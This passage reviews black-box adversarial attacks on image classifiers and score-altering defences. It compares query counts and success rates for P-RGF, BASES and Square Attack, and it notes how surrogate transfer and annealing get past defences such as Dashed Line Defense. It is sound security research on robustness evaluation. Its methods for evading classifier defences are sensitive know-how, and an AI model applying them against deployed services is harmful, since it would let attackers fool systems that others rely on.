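Cai and colleagues did this in their Cloud Vision test, changing the service's top label on 91 of 100 images with an average of 2.9 queries.

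Any new top label counted as a success, even if it was also correct. The service usually returns ten labels ranked by probability, so an attack could succeed by moving the original label to second place, which might not affect a program that reads the whole list. A stricter test would require every correct label to disappear from the list, or a particular wrong label to come first.

Random noise alone might also have changed some of the labels. Suya and colleagues found that the first query of Square Attack, which adds random noise before the attacker has any feedback, fooled Inception-v3 on about 35% of images. They used a looser bound (16/255) and a different target, so the rate for Cloud Vision could be much lower.

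Cai and colleagues compare their 2.9 queries with the eight that Huang and Zhang reported for TREMBA. The TREMBA figure comes from a separate test on ten images with four surrogates, so the comparison doesn't show which attack uses its surrogates better. Cai and colleagues' experiment does show that an attacker with only public models can disturb a real service's output within a few queries, but not that the attacker can make the service report something false.

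### When the scores are noisy

Some defences transform the image before classifying it. If the transformation is random, the same image gets slightly different scores each time, and the attacker's finite differences become unreliable.

Suppose the target's gradient has length one and the attacker queries at a distance of 0.05, about what Cheng and colleagues used for Inception-v3. A step along a typical random direction changes the loss by about 0.0001. A step along a surrogate gradient with α = 0.1 changes it by 0.005. If noise typically shifts the measured difference by 0.001, it hides the first change but not the second.

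Cheng and colleagues tested P-RGF against three such defences, using ℓ2 attacks limited to 10,000 queries. Randomisation transforms each image at random, JPEG compression discards fine detail, and the guided denoiser is a network designed to remove adversarial changes. Each cell gives the success rate and the mean number of queries used in successful attacks.

| Attack | Randomisation | JPEG compression | Guided denoiser |
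|---|---|---|---|
| RGF | 19.5%, 3,259 | 41.5%, 3,126 | 50.3%, 3,569 |
| P-RGF | 60.4%, 2,153 | 61.4%, 2,419 | 51.4%, 2,858 |
| RGF with tiling | 54.9%, 2,819 | 70.4%, 2,828 | 83.7%, 2,230 |
| P-RGF with tiling | 82.3%, 1,816 | 81.1%, 2,120 | 89.6%, 1,784 |

Both RGF and P-RGF succeeded on about 98% of images against undefended Inception-v3. Under randomisation, the surrogate tripled the success rate, so a prior can matter more when the feedback is noisy. Against the guided denoiser, the surrogate hardly changed the success rate but cut queries by 20%. It may have helped less there because a denoiser that always processes an image the same way adds no noise to the slopes.

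Part of the gain under randomisation may come from smoothness. Cheng and colleagues smoothed the surrogate's gradient in these tests, and tiling alone raised RGF's success rate from 19.5% to 54.9%. But when both attacks used tiling, the surrogate still added 27 percentage points to the success rate. These results don't include a plain transfer attack, so it isn't clear how often the surrogate would have succeeded without feedback.

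P-RGF isn't designed for noisy scores. It estimates the length of the target's gradient from measured slopes, which noise makes larger. In the example above, the attacker would estimate α at about 0.01 instead of 0.1 and rely too little on the surrogate. A version that allowed for noise might do better.

### Scores that mislead on purpose

A defender can also alter the scores after classification. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) changes the margin between the top two scores but keeps the top class. It divides the possible margins into intervals of length 6, and each interval into narrow bands. As the true margin falls, the reported margin falls in every other band and rises in the rest.

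With their settings, the target returns a margin of 0.6 for an image whose true margin is 4, and 3.2 for an image whose true margin is 2. An attacker who moves from the first image to the second halves the true margin but sees the returned margin rise, and so rejects the step.

Fu and colleagues tested this with Square Attack on 1,000 ImageNet images, using an ℓ∞ bound of 0.05 and 2,500 queries. They also tried versions of the attack that adapt to the defence. One version, which reversed the direction of the search whenever progress stalled, cut one model's accuracy from 61.7% to 41.5% against an earlier score-altering defence. The most effective version against the new defence was simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts an image that seems worse for the attack. The table gives the target's accuracy under attack, so higher numbers mean a better defence.

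| Target | Square Attack, undefended | Square Attack, defended | With annealing, undefended | With annealing, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50 | 1.6% | 72.3% | 58.1% | 60.9% |
| RegNet-Y | 3.1% | 76.4% | 61.5% | 66.3% |
| MaxViT-T | 15.1% | 91.0% | 78.0% | 81.4% |

The defence works very well against the ordinary attack. But the annealed attack is weak even on an undefended model, and the defence adds only three to five percentage points of accuracy against it. A better adaptive attack could lower accuracy further than the annealed one, which Fu and colleagues treat as the worst case.

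The defence's evaluation included no surrogate-based attacks. It used Square Attack on the grounds that BlackboxBench ranks it the strongest, but several surrogate-based attacks did better in that benchmark. This gap matters because the defence never changes the label, so an image that transfers from a surrogate still fools the target. For example, the first query in BASES uses no scores, and it fooled VGG-19 on more than half of the images.

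Surrogates also weaken the theoretical guarantee. Fu and colleagues prove that an attacker is very unlikely to succeed even with unlimited queries, but they assume that each step changes the true margin only slightly. They acknowledge that a much better image could move the attacker into the next interval, though they consider such jumps rare. An attacker with a good surrogate can make these jumps often, for example through the transfer steps in SimBA++.

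In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) alter the scores so that their gradient points as far as possible from the true one. They limit the total change in class probabilities and leave the top class unchanged. The alteration isn't random, so an attacker can't remove it by repeating a query and averaging the answers. They report state-of-the-art robustness against four attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary images. They focus on query-based attacks, which they distinguish from transfer attacks.

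They also claim to prove that the defence slows attacks that estimate gradients. Their theorem gives an upper limit on the size of the gradient after a given number of steps, and the defence raises that limit. A higher limit weakens the attacker's guarantee of progress, but it doesn't prove that the attacker makes less. Fu and colleagues make the same objection to the analysis of an earlier defence.

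This defence could mislead P-RGF, which reverses the surrogate's gradient if following it seems to lower the target's loss. When the reported scores make the loss seem to fall in a direction where it actually rises, P-RGF reverses a good gradient. An attacker who followed the surrogate without checking would avoid this mistake. Methods that use scores to correct a surrogate therefore need those scores to be accurate, and each method needs to be tested separately against altered scores.

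An attacker can also ignore the scores and use a hard-label attack, which neither defence is meant to stop, though this usually takes more queries. Other defences store past queries and look for sequences that resemble an attack, which gives the attacker more reason to use few queries. But a low query count on an unmonitored target doesn't show whether these defences would detect the same attack.

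### Trading computation for queries

Many surrogate-based attacks first query the target with a transferred image, so more computation beforehand can reduce the number of queries. Suya and colleagues compared transfer attacks by running each for 30 minutes per batch of five images instead of for a fixed number of steps. In targeted attacks on DenseNet-201, MIDI-FGSM rose from below 20% success to nearly 80% with enough running time. It also overtook a rival that was slightly better after 100 steps, because each MIDI-FGSM step took about half as long.

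The attacker can't easily tell when to stop. The adversarial examples fooled the surrogates on every image almost immediately, while the success rate on the target kept rising. Against an adversarially trained Inception-v3, the success rate peaked after about ten steps, even though the loss on the surrogates kept increasing.

The best attack can also depend on whether queries or computing time are scarcer. Suya and colleagues compared two attacks on Inception-v3 in a setting where the attacker sees only the model's predicted labels. With the same small number of queries, a Bayesian optimisation attack fooled the model on more images than RayS, a random search. With the same computing time, RayS did much better.

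### What a paper should report

Suya and colleagues recommend comparing attacks that have the same information, including targeted attacks, tight bounds and robust targets, and reporting local running time. Besides the usual details of averaging and tuning, a reader needs to know:

- which data and classes the target and the surrogates learned from, and whether their architectures are related
- how many scores the target returns, and whether it rounds, randomises or alters them
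- how often the first query succeeds, before the attacker has any feedback
- how many queries the attacker made beforehand, for example to retrain a surrogate
- what counts as success, especially when the target returns a list of labels
- how long the computation takes per image, and on what hardware

The headline figure for BASES on VGG-19 is three queries per image. The attack used the target's scores and 20 surrogates trained on ImageNet, as was the target. In targeted attacks with an ℓ∞ bound of 16/255, it succeeded on 54% of images at the first query and 96% within 50 queries. Each query took about 18 seconds of computation on one RTX 2080 Ti graphics card.
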